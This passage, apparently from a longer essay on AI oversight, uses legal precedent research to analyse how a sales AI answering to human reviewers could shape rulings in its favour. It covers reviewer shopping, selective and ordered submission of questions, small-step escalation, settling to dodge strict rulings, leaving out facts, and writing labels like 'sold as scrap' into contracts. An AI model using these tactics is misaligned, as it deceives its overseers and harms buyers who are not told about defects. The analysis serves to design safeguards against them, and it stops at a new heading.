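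These arrangements work because the chooser doesn't know what answer it will need, or because someone with the opposite interest has a say. An AI could meet the first condition by naming a reviewer for all machinery questions before it knows which machines it will sell. But if its work always benefits from leniency, it could still name the most lenient person available, so someone representing the buyers would also need a say.

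Klerman and Reilly suggest letting each side in a domain-name dispute exclude one or two companies before a random draw. In the example of five reviewers with permission rates from 10% to 50%, the AI would exclude the strictest reviewer and the buyers' representative would exclude the most lenient. The average permission rate of the remaining three would still be 30%. If only the AI could exclude someone, the average would rise to 35%. The more recent *Procedure, Substance, and Judge Shopping* (2026) also concludes that giving both parties some choice of judge may be the only realistic solution.

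The AI doesn't have to choose the reviewer to get an expert. It can state that the question concerns hydraulics, and the system can pick at random from the reviewers who know hydraulics. The AI might still mislabel a question to reach a friendlier group, and a group of specialists may share a bias, for example if every hydraulics reviewer is a former dealer. For urgent questions, the AI could use whoever is on duty, as long as it can't hold the question until a reviewer it prefers is working. The ruling could settle that one sale but become a precedent only if a second reviewer, picked at random and given time to think, agreed with it.

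## What can be gained by choosing which questions are asked, and in what order?

Even if reviewers were chosen by lottery and every case were described fairly, the AI could still decide which cases the reviewers see. An AI that sells hundreds of machines always has several questions it could ask. It can raise one today and hold another back until the precedents look more favourable, or it can deal with a case quietly so that nobody rules on it. Lawyers call it strategic litigation when a party chooses, times or drops cases for their effect on future law.

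### Playing for rules

In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the legal scholar Marc Galanter distinguished one-shotters from repeat players. One-shotters, such as a divorcing spouse or an injured driver, rarely go to court and care mainly about winning. Repeat players, such as insurers and prosecutors, have many similar cases over time. They have little at stake in any one case, so they can accept a worse result in it to get a better rule. They settle the cases they expect to produce a rule that is bad for them, since a settlement usually sets no precedent, and fight or appeal the cases likely to produce a good one. Galanter therefore expected precedents to lean towards repeat players, even in courts that apply the rules impartially.

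One of his examples is the US Solicitor General, who decides which of the federal government's defeats go to the Supreme Court. Figures from the 1960s and early 1970s showed the Solicitor General approving appeals in a tenth of the cases where one was possible, while the government's opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. This selectiveness did little for the government's success rate, which was about 70%, compared with about two-thirds for appellants in general. But the defeats the government didn't appeal never became Supreme Court precedents, a benefit that success rates don't measure.

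Galanter called his argument speculative and noted several weaknesses. Few disputes depend on what the rule is, and large organisations act through employees with interests of their own. Insurance staff, for example, sometimes take a large claim to court because settling would endanger their careers, even when the company would do better to settle. An AI would have fewer such conflicts of interest, because a single model can handle every sale and every copy will share any long-run aim it has.

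### Losing by winning

In *The Rule of Law and the Litigation Process* (1999), the legal scholar Catherine Albiston looked for this effect in judicial opinions interpreting a new law, the Family and Medical Leave Act of 1993. The Act gives many American workers up to twelve weeks of unpaid leave to recover from an illness or care for a child or sick relative. Albiston describes a paradox of "losing by winning", in which a worker with a strong claim may well get a good settlement, but the case then drops out of the opinions that later judges use to interpret the law.

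An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Of 100 workers who sue their employers, 60 have strong claims. The employers recognise 50 of these and settle them. They fight the other 50 cases and win the 40 in which the claim is weak. In the court decisions, employers would win 80% of the time, although most of the workers were in the right, most of those were paid, and no judge made a mistake. Albiston also describes how early opinions can shape later ones, so a slant in the decisions from a statute's first few years may last.

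We can't tell from opinions alone how strong the settled claims were, so it is hard to measure how far settlement has changed the law. Research on who wins in court has a similar weakness. *The Two Motifs of "Why the Haves Come Out Ahead"*, one of several essays written for the article's 25th anniversary, reports that a large body of research confirms that repeat players succeed. But much of that research compares organisations with individuals, and organisations also tend to have more money and better lawyers. Another anniversary essay, *A Classic at 25* (1999), concludes that nobody had yet shown that repeat playing matters, or even that the "haves" come out ahead in litigation.

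Clermont and Schwab's later figures on job discrimination are just as hard to interpret. Employees who sue for discrimination settle early less often than other plaintiffs and win less often both before and at trial. Employers appeal more of the employees' victories, and on appeal the employees again do worse. Employers could produce this pattern by choosing which cases to fight, but a large number of weak claims would produce it too. The evidence that repeat players often win is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they win by choosing their cases.

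### From law schools to grade schools

The most famous series of deliberately chosen cases led up to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against segregated public schools. In 1896, the Supreme Court had allowed states to separate people by race if the facilities were equal. In the 1930s, lawyers for the NAACP, the leading Black civil rights organisation, began to attack this rule where it was weakest.

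They concentrated on law schools and other graduate programmes. Many Southern states had no law school at all for Black students, so the inequality was obvious, and building an equal one for a handful of applicants would have been expensive. Judges also knew from experience what a good law school offers. Admitting a few adults to a university alarmed white voters less than integrating classrooms full of children.

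In 1938, the Supreme Court ruled that Missouri couldn't meet its duty by paying for a Black student to study law in another state. Texas later opened a separate law school for Black students. In 1950, the Court found that this school couldn't match the University of Texas in qualities such as reputation and the influence of its graduates. On the same day, it ruled against Oklahoma, which had admitted a Black graduate student but made him sit apart from others. The Court said this limited his ability to study and to exchange views with other students.

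The Court didn't overrule the 1896 decision in any of these cases. But if equality includes reputation and conversation, hardly any separate school can be equal. In *Brown*, the Court cited both 1950 decisions and applied their reasoning to children.

The campaign was less orderly than it looks in hindsight. According to the historian Mark Tushnet, its lawyers often had to adapt to whatever money, plaintiffs and local support they could find. Even so, they left the hardest question until they had won easier ones.

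### Keeping a question from the court

Other lawyers have worked to prevent a ruling. For decades, federal appeals courts had held that the Fair Housing Act forbids some policies that harm minorities more than others, even if nobody intended to discriminate. The Supreme Court had never decided the question, and civil rights groups feared it would disagree.

In 2011, the Court agreed to hear *Magner v. Gallagher*, in which landlords claimed that the city of St. Paul, Minnesota, enforced its housing code in a way that hurt Black tenants. The city withdrew its appeal a few weeks before the argument. Thomas Perez, who ran the Justice Department's civil rights division, had urged the withdrawal, and the department declined to join two whistleblower lawsuits against the city. Republicans in Congress called this an improper bargain, while Perez and the department defended the decision.

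The Court then took up the same question in a case from Mount Holly, New Jersey, where residents were fighting the demolition of their largely Black and Hispanic neighbourhood. That case settled in November 2013, again just before the argument. The Court finally decided the question in 2015, in a Texas case, upholding the broad reading of the law by five votes to four. The same nine justices had been on the Court throughout, so it might not have issued the ruling that civil rights groups feared even if the earlier cases had gone ahead. But the government had meanwhile issued a regulation supporting the broad reading, which may have helped in so close a case.

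A government can also avoid a precedent by accepting defeat. In January 2025, President Trump ordered an end to automatic citizenship for children born in the United States to parents who were there illegally. Judges blocked the order nationwide. In *Trump v. CASA*, which the Supreme Court heard that May, the government asked the justices to limit such blocks but did not ask them to decide whether the order was lawful.

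Justice Elena Kagan, a former Solicitor General, saw that if each ruling protected only the people who had sued, the government could lose every case and still apply the order to everyone else. The winners would have nothing to appeal, and the government could choose not to appeal. PBS's *Kagan says 'there's no way' she'd bring birthright citizenship case* quotes her as saying, "You need somebody to lose, but nobody's going to lose in this case". According to Mediaite's *Trump-Appointed Justice’s Quip Draws Laughter After Kagan Torpedoes Sauer In Court*, she added that in the government's position she would never bring the case to the Supreme Court.

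Solicitor General John Sauer promised that the government would seek review. The Court then limited nationwide injunctions, and Farella Braun + Martel's *Trusting the Department of Justice* notes that the majority opinion relied partly on that promise. The citizenship question did reach the Court, and when the justices heard it in 2026, most seemed inclined to rule against the government, according to OPB's *Supreme Court majority seems inclined to rule against Trump on birthright citizenship* (2026). So the government didn't avoid this precedent, but it had given its word in open court and the whole country was watching.

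In less prominent cases, the government can choose which losses to appeal. Epps (2026), in *The Solicitor General's Utility Function*, quotes former FBI director James Comey, who said that the Trump administration appeals only a fraction of its losses and takes perhaps a couple of dozen cases out of hundreds to the Supreme Court, which makes its high success rate there misleading. The government can also take its time. In September 2025, after an appeals court ruled against deportations under an eighteenth-century wartime law, the government asked the full appeals court to reconsider rather than rush to the Supreme Court as it had in other disputes (Law Dork, 2025).

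### Why people admire the school cases

The NAACP's lawyers chose their cases as deliberately as any government, and few people now hold it against them, mainly because segregation was a grave injustice. That can't be the whole defence, though, because almost everyone who picks cases strategically believes in their cause, and an AI might too.

In every case, the NAACP's lawyers faced the state's own lawyers, who could contest the facts and warn the judges where the argument would lead. The NAACP opposed segregation publicly, so its success never depended on the judges misunderstanding its aim. Its clients had few alternatives to suing, since Southern states kept most Black citizens from voting. The rulings limited what powerful governments could do to other people.

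An AI that selects cases about its own conduct has none of these defences. Nobody argues the other side, and a reviewer who sees a question about a fan belt doesn't know that one about the excavator comes next. The AI could also ask openly for a different rule. By selecting the cases, it gains freedom for itself or its client, and the buyers who lose out don't know that anyone is deciding the question. The selection would be easier to defend if the AI announced the whole series of questions in advance and someone represented the buyers.

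Some people who shared the aim of the school desegregation cases still criticized them. The legal scholar Derrick Bell argued in 1976 that civil rights lawyers had pursued integration while many Black parents mainly wanted better schools. A lawyer trying to establish a rule can neglect what the client wants, and an AI could likewise delay a client's sale because a different machine would make a better test case.

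Avoiding a ruling isn't always wrong, either. The Mount Holly settlement gave residents homes or money after years of uncertainty, and it would have been harsh to make them risk that over a question of national law. By contrast, an AI that avoids a ruling on the excavator is usually protecting only a higher price.

### How the order of votes picks the rule

Order can matter even if every reviewer is well informed and every question is fair. For example, a panel of three reviewers might choose by majority among three rules for what a seller must say about old repairs. Under "Silence", the seller need not mention any repair unless the buyer asks. Under "Major", the seller must disclose repairs to major parts. Under "All", the seller must disclose every repair.

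| | Best rule | Next best | Worst rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Silence | Major | All |
| Reviewer 2 | Major | All | Silence |
| Reviewer 3 | All | Silence | Major |

One reason for Reviewer 3's ranking is that partial disclosure could mislead buyers more than no disclosure would, because buyers who hear about some repairs may assume there were no others.

Two of the three reviewers prefer Silence to Major, two prefer Major to All, and two prefer All to Silence. Whichever rule the panel adopts, a majority would rather have another one. Stearns (2013), in *Grains of Sand or Butterfly Effect*, uses the same pattern to explain what precedent does in a court. Without precedent, the panel could keep voting to replace one rule with another forever. Precedent stops this by preventing the panel from returning to a rule it has already rejected, but the result then depends on where the voting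 started.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence or Major | Silence | Silence or All | All |
| Major or All | Major | Major or Silence | Silence |
| All or Silence | All | All or Major | Major |

An AI that wants Silence should therefore first ask the panel whether sellers must disclose every repair or only the major ones, which sounds like a concession that they must disclose something. Once the panel has chosen Major, the AI asks it to compare Major with Silence, and the panel chooses Silence.

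Reviewers could resist by voting tactically. In the first row of the table, Reviewer 1 could foresee that a vote for Silence will lead to All, Reviewer 1's least preferred result, and vote for Major instead. Major would then win both votes. But Reviewer 1 has to know what the next question will be, and the AI may be the only one who knows.

The trick also works only when the reviewers' majority preferences form a circle. If Reviewer 3 preferred Major to Silence, Major would beat both other rules, and no order of questions could defeat it. With three reviewers, three rules and every ranking equally likely, a circle arises in only 12 of 216 combinations of rankings, or about 6%. An AI would need to know its reviewers' views well to find such a case.

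Similar cases create a more common opportunity. In *From Lujan to Laidlaw*, Stearns imagines nine justices and two lawsuits, one over air pollution and one over water pollution. Three justices see a difference between the suits and would allow only the air suit. Three would allow both, and three would allow neither. If the Court decides both suits on the same day, the air suit goes ahead by six votes to three and the water suit fails by the same margin. If the air suit comes first, it still goes ahead, but the six justices who see no difference then treat it as a precedent and allow the water suit too. If the water suit comes first, both fail.

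Something close to this happened in 1982, when the Supreme Court ruled on measures in Washington and California that restricted the use of busing to integrate schools. It struck down Washington's and upheld California's on the same day. By Stearns's count, a majority of the justices thought the two cases were indistinguishable. If either case had arrived a year before the other, its outcome might have determined the other's. Stearns accepts that some justices might have changed their votes to avoid that result.

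### Do limits on who may sue help?

To have standing to sue in a United States federal court, a plaintiff must have suffered an injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Related rules exclude disputes that have ended or haven't properly begun. Stearns argues that these rules make it harder to put cases in a favourable order, because plaintiffs have to wait for events they don't control. He claims only that the rules have this effect, not that the justices intended it.

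In his view, courts are suspicious of people who devise a lawsuit in order to make law, and more welcoming to people who want relief and make law along the way. The same distinction is useful for an AI, and one way to draw it is to ask whether the AI would still want a ruling that applied only to the excavator. An AI that needs an answer to complete the sale would, while one that is building up precedents would probably save the question for a better case.

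The legal scholar Jonathan Siegel calls the idea that courts wait for cases to turn up a "Great Myth". Interest groups look for ideal plaintiffs, and people deliberately put themselves in a position to suffer the injury that standing requires. A group that loses on standing can return with a better plaintiff. In 1961, the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Connecticut's ban on contraceptives, and four years later it struck down the same law in a case brought by the same activists. Siegel writes that standing rules throw "a few grains of sand" into the machinery. Siegel (2024) returns to the theme in a section on removing the courts' "particular case" mask.

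Heather Elliott, another legal scholar, objects that the rules favour companies. A company restricted by a regulation can easily show an injury, but the people the regulation protects often can't. Companies, which already have the most influence elsewhere, therefore have more control over which cases reach the courts.

Stearns replies that even a short delay can change the law, because judges retire. He calculates that if one justice leaves before a case that would have been decided five to four, the outcome has a 5/9 chance of changing. That figure is an upper limit, because it is the chance that the departing justice was in the majority, and the outcome changes only if the successor disagrees with that justice.

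Stearns also points out that two new justices joined the Court between the Connecticut cases, and that both voted to strike down the law. But the other five justices who voted that way in 1965 were already on the Court in 1961, and five votes would have been a majority without the newcomers. So the delay changed the result, as Stearns suggests, only if at least one of those five would have voted differently in 1961.

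His argument about the durability of precedent is stronger. If lawyers bring a case because the current judges are friendly, later judges with other views will have less reason to respect the result. A precedent that arose by chance doesn't have this weakness. Reviewers might think the same way about an AI's precedents. If they learn that the AI waited for a worn fan belt before asking about repairs, they will have a good reason to reopen the ruling.

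For an AI that handles many cases, though, Siegel's criticism is hard to answer. Its designers could forbid hypothetical questions and require every submission to concern a sale in progress, but an AI with hundreds of machines in stock would soon have a real sale that raised a question about a fan belt. Elliott's criticism applies too, since the AI is like the regulated company and the buyers are like the people the regulation protects.

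### A company that refers its own cases

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has had a similar arrangement since 2020, when it set up the Oversight Board to review its decisions about posts. Users can appeal to the Board after trying Meta's own appeals process, and Meta can also refer cases. The Board chooses which cases to hear. In its first year, users sent it hundreds of thousands of appeals, and it decided about twenty cases.

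The Board's decision on a particular post binds Meta unless obeying it would break the law. Meta also commits to treating identical posts in the same context alike, where it finds this feasible. The Board's charter gives earlier decisions precedential value in similar cases. Meta must respond to the Board's policy recommendations but doesn't have to follow them.

The Board relies on Meta for much of its information. In January 2021, the company, then called Facebook, suspended Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol and referred the suspension to the Board. The Board asked Facebook 46 questions. Facebook refused to answer seven and answered two only in part. The Board upheld the suspension in May but objected to its indefinite length.

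Facebook hadn't mentioned cross-check in its referral. Under this programme, the company gave prominent users' posts extra review before taking them down. When the Board asked about cross-check, Facebook said it applied to a small number of decisions. That September, The Wall Street Journal reported from leaked documents that the programme had covered 5.8 million users in 2020 and had shielded some of them from the normal rules. The Board then complained publicly that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming. Facebook accepted that its wording could seem misleading, but explained that the number of decisions was small compared with the millions it made every day.

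Users' appeals prevent Meta from keeping most subjects away from the Board. They didn't prevent this for cross-check, because people can't appeal special treatment they have never heard of. The buyer of the excavator is in the same position. In Meta's case, an employee with access to internal documents exposed the practice, but an AI that works alone has no colleague who could expose what it does.

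After the dispute, Facebook asked the Board for an opinion on cross-check. In December 2022 the Board made 32 recommendations and said the programme seemed designed more to serve the business than to meet the company's stated commitment to human rights. This was policy advice, so none of it was binding. A programme that covers millions of users doesn't fit easily into a case about one post, so Meta may have had no other suitable way to ask. But an AI that can choose between binding rulings and non-binding guidance could seek a ruling when it expects permission and guidance when it expects a refusal.

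### From a fan belt to a welded frame

The machinery AI can use the order of its questions much as litigants could use the order of Stearns's lawsuits. Three reviewers will rule on whether it may stay silent about a replaced fan belt and about the excavator's rebuilt pump. The lenient reviewer would allow silence about both, and the strict reviewer about neither. The third would allow it only about the belt, because he sees a difference between the two repairs.

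If the AI submits both questions together, the panel allows silence about the belt and requires disclosure of the pump, each by two votes to one. If the AI asks about the belt first, the panel allows silence, and the AI asks about the pump later. The lenient reviewer votes for silence again. The strict reviewer, who most wanted disclosure, disliked the first ruling but sees no difference between one repair and another, and so follows the precedent. That reviewer's vote decides the result, and the panel allows silence about the pump by two votes to one.

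Small steps can take the AI further. On a scale of seriousness, a fan belt might be 1 and the wheel loader's welded frame 10. If the AI has permission for the belt and asks next about the frame, it may have a 5% chance. If it moves up one grade at a time, each case looks much like the last, and its chance at each step may be 90%. The chance of getting all nine further permissions is

0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39

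or about eight times the chance of getting there in one jump. Even if the AI stops at the first refusal, it gains permission for five or six more grades on average.

Courts also move by small steps, with good reason, because judges can see the effects of one ruling before they make the next. The danger here is that only one party asks. Someone acting for the buyers could start at the other end, with a ruling that sellers must disclose flood damage, and work down through the frame and the pump. The two series would meet somewhere in the middle, at a point that depended on what the reviewers thought of the cases there. When only the AI asks, its series can continue until a reviewer refuses.

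The AI can also avoid ever being refused. Its formal incentive not to ask is strongest when it may stay silent until someone forbids it, and in that situation it can do something like settling a case. If it expects a strict ruling on the excavator, it can tell this buyer about the pump. On the earlier figures, it loses 9 by doing so, but a strict ruling would have made it lose another 9 on each of the next 50 sales, or 450 in total. This buyer is treated honestly and has nothing to complain about, so the next 50 buyers don't get the rule that would have protected them.

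An AI that predicts its reviewers reasonably well can shape the store of precedents by choosing which cases to submit. Suppose reviewers would allow silence in half of 100 new cases and refuse it in the other half, and the AI predicts each answer correctly 80% of the time. If it submits only the cases where it expects permission, the reviewers will allow silence in 40 and refuse it in 10. If software like Chen and Zhang's later retrieves the most similar precedents for a new case, it will draw on a store in which four out of five rulings favour silence, although the reviewers would have allowed it in only half of the original 100 cases.

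A reviewer who finds that an AI is seldom refused should therefore look at the records of sales it never asked about. Those records would also show where it made an unexplained exception for a single buyer.

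## How easily can an unwelcome precedent be distinguished?

A strict ruling restricts the AI only in the later cases that the ruling covers, and the AI usually decides which cases those are. It can't deny that reviewer B ruled against it, but it can always point to something about the new machine, buyer or contract that B never considered. Lord Leggatt, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, asked in a speech what following a past decision involves when the facts of every case are different.

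Courts have the same freedom. Legal realists doubt that precedent really binds judges. According to a 2022 post on Leiter Reports, a philosophy blog, they worry that judges can often properly distinguish the precedents that stand in the way of a decision they want for moral or political reasons, not that judges ignore precedent. How often a decision-maker can do this depends on exactly what a precedent settles.

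### Precedent as a ranking of reasons

The philosopher John Horty developed a widely used answer called the reason model. It describes a case by its factors, which are features that count for one side or the other. *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins, 2026) explains the model with an airline passenger who wanted to bring a pet crocodile on board. The crocodile was on a leash or in a cage, which favoured the passenger, but it was a safety or hygiene risk, which favoured the airline. The court ruled for the airline because of the risk. This ranked the risk above the leash or cage, and later courts have to respect that ranking.

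Now another passenger brings a dog that is also on a leash and also a risk, but is an assistance animal. The first court ranked the leash below the risk, so the court can't use the leash as its reason to rule for this passenger, but it can use the dog's status as an assistance animal, which the first court never weighed.

In symbols, a case has a set W of factors for the winner, a set L of factors for the loser, and the court's stated reason R, which is some or all of W. The case then ranks reasons as follows:

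U < V whenever U ⊆ L and R ⊆ V

Here U is any set of the loser's factors in the case, V is any set of the winner's factors that contains the stated reason, and ⊆ means "is contained in". A body of precedent is inconsistent if it ranks U below V and V below U. A court may make a new decision only if adding it keeps the body consistent.

Horty also described a weaker version, the result model, which ignores the stated reason. A precedent binds only if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won:

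W(old) ⊆ W(new) and L(new) ⊆ L(old)

For a precedent to bind, the new case must contain every factor that favoured the winner and no extra factor that favours the loser. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) treats this rule as the special case of the reason model where the court's reason lists every factor on the winning side.

### A forklift with worn brakes

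Suppose the AI is selling a forklift with worn brakes to a professional dealer. Two factors favour disclosure: the defect is dangerous, and an ordinary inspection wouldn't reveal it. Only the buyer's profession favours silence. Reviewer B rules that the AI must tell the buyer, and gives the danger as the only reason. The AI then has five more machines to sell.

| Later sale | Factors for disclosure | Factors for silence | Reason model | Result model |
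|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same factors | Dangerous, hidden | Professional buyer | Must disclose | Must disclose |
| Private buyer | Dangerous, hidden | None | Must disclose | Must disclose |
| Scrap sale | Dangerous, hidden | Professional buyer, sold as scrap | Free | Free |
| Visible defect | Dangerous | Professional buyer | Must disclose | Free |
| Harmless defect | Hidden | Professional buyer | Free | Free |

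In the scrap sale, the AI can't justify silence by the buyer's profession alone, because the danger outweighed the profession in B. It has to rely on the fact that the sale is for scrap, which B didn't address.

*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025), which tests language models on legal reasoning, defines two kinds of distinction. One is a factor that favored the precedent's winner but is missing from the new case, such as the hidden wear. The other is a factor that favors the loser's side and appears only in the new case, such as the scrap sale. Under the result model, the AI can use either kind to avoid following the precedent. Under the reason model, a new factor for silence is enough, but a missing factor for disclosure helps only if it was part of B's reason.

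Distinguishing the ruling lets the AI go ahead with the scrap sale only if the AI may act without asking until someone forbids it. Otherwise, it still needs permission for the sale.

In both models, B's ruling outranks only the factors present in the case B decided, so a refusal in an easy case binds the AI very little. By contrast, if B had required disclosure even though the buyer was a professional, the forklift was scrap and the price was low, the AI could not have used any of those facts later. An AI that expects a refusal therefore does best to ask about a case in which as few facts as possible favour non-disclosure.

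The AI could also leave such facts out of its submission. If it never mentions that the forklift's buyer is a dealer, the record won't show that the danger outweighs the buyer's profession. In the next case involving a dealer, the AI can then present the profession as a new factor, even though the first buyer was a dealer too.

### Reading a ruling down to its facts

A court can also escape a precedent by reading the reason for the earlier decision more narrowly, which Mullins calls restrictive reinterpretation. In the sale with the visible defect, the AI might claim that B must have relied on the hidden wear as well as the danger. Judges have used this method to soften harsh law. Common employment, an old English doctrine, made workers liable instead of their employers when they injured a colleague. Before its abolition, the House of Lords limited the doctrine by reading the earlier cases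 as applying only to colleagues engaged in the same activity.

Distinguishing and reinterpreting a precedent look similar but have opposite effects on later cases. A court that lets the assistance dog on board adds a ranking, because later courts must place an assistance animal above the same risk. If a later court reinterprets that decision as also depending on the leash, it removes the ranking, and a passenger with an unleashed assistance dog can lose. Mullins proves that if courts may reinterpret without limit, the reason model becomes equivalent to the result model. B's explanation would then have no force of its own, and the AI could stay silent about the visible defect.

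For this reason, Mullins treats reinterpretation as a limited form of overruling and suggests confining it to courts that can overrule. An AI cannot overrule its reviewers. Its designers could let it distinguish rulings but not reinterpret them, as long as the system stored each reviewer's reason with the ruling.

An AI could get around this rule by renaming its argument. It could list "visible defect" as a new factor favouring silence, instead of claiming that B relied on the hidden wear. Mullins considers the same move for the missing leash and finds it reasonable in that case, but not in every case. For example, if a company is accused of stealing a trade secret, the absence of a bribe doesn't count in its favour, even though a bribe would count against it.

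Repeated rulings make reinterpretation harder. Suppose B requires disclosure of another dangerous defect to another dealer, again because of the danger, but this time the defect was in plain view. The AI can no longer claim that B's reason included hidden wear, unless it interprets the same reason differently in the two rulings. Mullins thinks this would look opportunistic, though it may not be strictly forbidden. Looking opportunistic can restrain a judge who has to publish an opinion, but it won't restrain an AI whose reading nobody else sees.

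### Who decides which factors are present?

The models take the factors of a case as given, but in practice someone has to choose them, often from several true descriptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* illustrates this with a case about a person who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle that contained a decomposing snail. The manufacturer had to pay, although the two had no contract. The ginger beer could be described as a drink, a consumable, an article for human use or a thing that could injure someone if carelessly made, and the precedent covers more cases with each successive description. Similarly, the system could store B's reason as "worn brakes" or as "a dangerous defect", and only the second would cover a cracked lifting fork.

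Many factors are also matters of degree. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021) gives the example of trade secrets, where a company has a factor in its favour if it guards its secret well and a factor against it if it does nothing. Many companies fall in between and have neither. Brakes also wear gradually, so the AI has to decide when they become dangerous. If it decides that these brakes aren't quite dangerous yet, B's ruling doesn't apply, and the AI doesn't need to distinguish it.

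An AI could also distinguish an unwelcome precedent by treating missing information as proof that a fact is absent. Mullins asks whether a court that doesn't know if an animal was leashed should conclude that it wasn't. Similarly, an AI with no evidence that anyone plans to drive the forklift might record that nobody will.

The AI can even create the factor it needs. A judge rules on events that have already happened, but the AI is still arranging the sale. It writes the contract, so it can label any machine "sold as scrap". A buyer who plans to repair the forklift and use it may sign without objecting. If the system treats the label as the factor, the AI can avoid every strict ruling on dangerous machines. It would be safer to ask whether anyone will drive the forklift again, although the AI will probably answer that question too.

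### Sixty-seven million possible cases

Even with a fixed list of factors that nobody can dispute, the AI would find plenty of differences between a new case and a precedent. CATO, an AI system for arguing about US trade secret law, uses 26 factors, 13 for each side. Each factor can be present or absent, so there are 2²⁶ = 67,108,864 possible case descriptions. Bench-Capon argues that this makes it far too easy to distinguish a precedent under the result model, and that the reason model only partly solves the problem.

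One of Bench-Capon's examples is *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, which Mason won. The case was about the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade. In Bench-Capon's analysis, the three factors in Mason's favour were that he had taken security measures, that his product was unique, and that the distillery knew the recipe was confidential. The two factors against him were that he had disclosed the recipe in negotiations and that others could work it out from the drink.

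Under the result model, this precedent binds a new case only if all three factors that favored Mason are present and none of the 11 other factors for the defendant is. The other ten factors for the plaintiff and the two that Mason overcame can each be present or absent, so the precedent binds 2¹² = 4,096 of the 67 million possible descriptions, or one in 16,384. If the court's only reason had been the security measures, the reason model would raise this to 2¹⁴ = 16,384 descriptions, or one in 4,096. These fractions exaggerate how rarely the precedent would bind, because real cases usually have only a handful of factors and most of the possible descriptions would never occur.

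A calculation for the forklift gives a better idea of the AI's chances. Suppose there are 13 possible factors for silence, and B's ruling dealt with one of them. If each of the other 12 turns up independently in 10% of later sales, the chance that a sale has at least one of them is

1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.72

so the AI could distinguish B's ruling in 72% of the sales it would otherwise cover. If each factor turned up in 20% of sales, the figure would be 93%.

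Bench-Capon's remedy is to apply precedents to one issue at a time. A trade secret claim breaks down into questions such as whether the information was valuable, whether the owner kept it secret and whether the other side got it improperly. These break down further, until no question depends on more than five things, each true or false. Five such things can combine in at most 2⁵ = 32 ways, so no question needs more than 32 precedents. Some need far fewer, and some precedents settle several questions. Bench-Capon estimates that fewer than 150 would settle every question, even under the result model. An earlier program for predicting trade secret cases used more than 180.

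For example, suppose a company guarded a product that others could easily copy, until a rival bribed one of its employees. The distillery in *Mason* broke a confidence but didn't bribe anyone, so if courts compare whole cases, the rival can distinguish *Mason* on that ground. If they compare issues, the bribe belongs to a different question, and *Mason* still settles whether information can be valuable when others could copy it. Under the result model, the rival could still object that Mason's product was unique. Under the reason model, that objection fails too, because the court didn't mention uniqueness in its opinion on this point.

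For the forklift, the issues might be whether the defect could hurt someone, whether the buyer could be expected to find it, and whether anyone will use the machine. Selling the forklift for scrap affects only the last issue. A ruling that dealers can't be expected to find worn brakes would still bind the AI when it sells scrap, and the AI would have to argue that nobody will drive the forklift. If only three of the 12 other factors bear on the issue that B settled, the chance of finding a usable difference falls from 72% to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

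Someone still has to decide which factors belong to which issue, and the choice isn't obvious. Security measures seem to concern secrecy, for example, but Bench-Capon also listed them under value, partly to fit the decision in *Mason*. An AI that could move factors between issues would regain much of its freedom. The estimate of 150 precedents also covers only one mature area of law with clear factors, and Bench-Capon admits it gives "a rather sanguine view". In a new area, there may be too few precedents to settle even one issue. An AI that sells machines, hires drivers and negotiates leases would also need a separate set of precedents for each activity.

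### Does distinguishing change the rule?

Legal philosophers disagree about what a court is doing when it distinguishes a precedent. On one view, every precedent lays down a rule, and a court that distinguishes the precedent rewrites its rule. B's rule might be "tell buyers about dangerous defects". The AI rewrites it as "tell buyers about dangerous defects unless the machine is sold as scrap".

The philosopher Joseph Raz held a version of this view that limits the rewriting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he required the new rule to keep all the conditions of the old one and still support the result of the original case. These limits exclude very little. If the original forklift was red, the AI could add "unless the machine is yellow" and satisfy both. Raz's account also suggests that a court may make only the changes the earlier court would have made if it had faced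 the new facts. The encyclopedia's objection is that courts don't in fact restrict themselves in this way.

An AI's designers could impose that limit anyway, and it would be easier to apply than it is in court. Judges often have to guess what a dead colleague would have thought, whereas the AI can ask reviewer B, who is probably still at work.

The legal scholar Larry Alexander considers such limits illusory, because a judge who wants a forbidden rule can always write an equivalent one that complies. In *Judges as Rulemakers*, Alexander and Sherwin (2004) defend a stricter view, in which judges lay down rules and later judges follow them. They accept that judges could then never properly distinguish a precedent, but consider this a minor drawback because they think the alternatives can't explain how precedent constrains anyone. They also concede that their model seems to resist change.

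The philosopher Grant Lamond rejects the idea that precedents are rules. In his view, a court decides what the balance of reasons favours on the facts before it, and later courts must treat that decision as correct. They can distinguish it only if doing so doesn't imply that the earlier court was wrong. This explains why England's Court of Appeal could distinguish decisions of the House of Lords but couldn't overrule them. If precedents were rules, distinguishing would let a lower court rewrite a higher court's rules, which would be strange. In *No Reasons*, McBride (2018) argues that Lamond describes Raz's position inaccurately. Horty takes a position close to Lamond's in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, arguing that courts are best understood as ranking reasons, not as making and modifying rules.

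On Lamond's account, yellow paint is no ground for distinguishing the precedent, because it gives nobody a reason to stay silent about brakes. The account has more trouble with a court that thinks the precedent was wrong from the start. An AI that believes dealers should look after themselves would think the balance of reasons never favoured disclosure, so any small difference might seem to justify silence. According to the encyclopedia, the court must still ask whether the new fact makes a stronger case against the earlier result than the original facts did. A sale for scrap meets this test if nobody will drive the forklift, but a change of model doesn't. Alexander doubts that people can generally make such comparisons.

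Alexander's strict rule against distinguishing is easier to defend for an AI than for a court. A court that can't distinguish a precedent has to impose a bad result on somebody, but an AI can usually obey the ruling for now and ask B to change it. Telling a scrap dealer about worn brakes, for example, does almost no harm. The case for strictness is weaker when obeying would do serious harm or an answer can't wait. A ban on distinguishing also wouldn't limit a permission that reviewer A had worded too broadly, and an AI that wants to stay silent has no reason to ask A to narrow it.

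### Distinguishing in private

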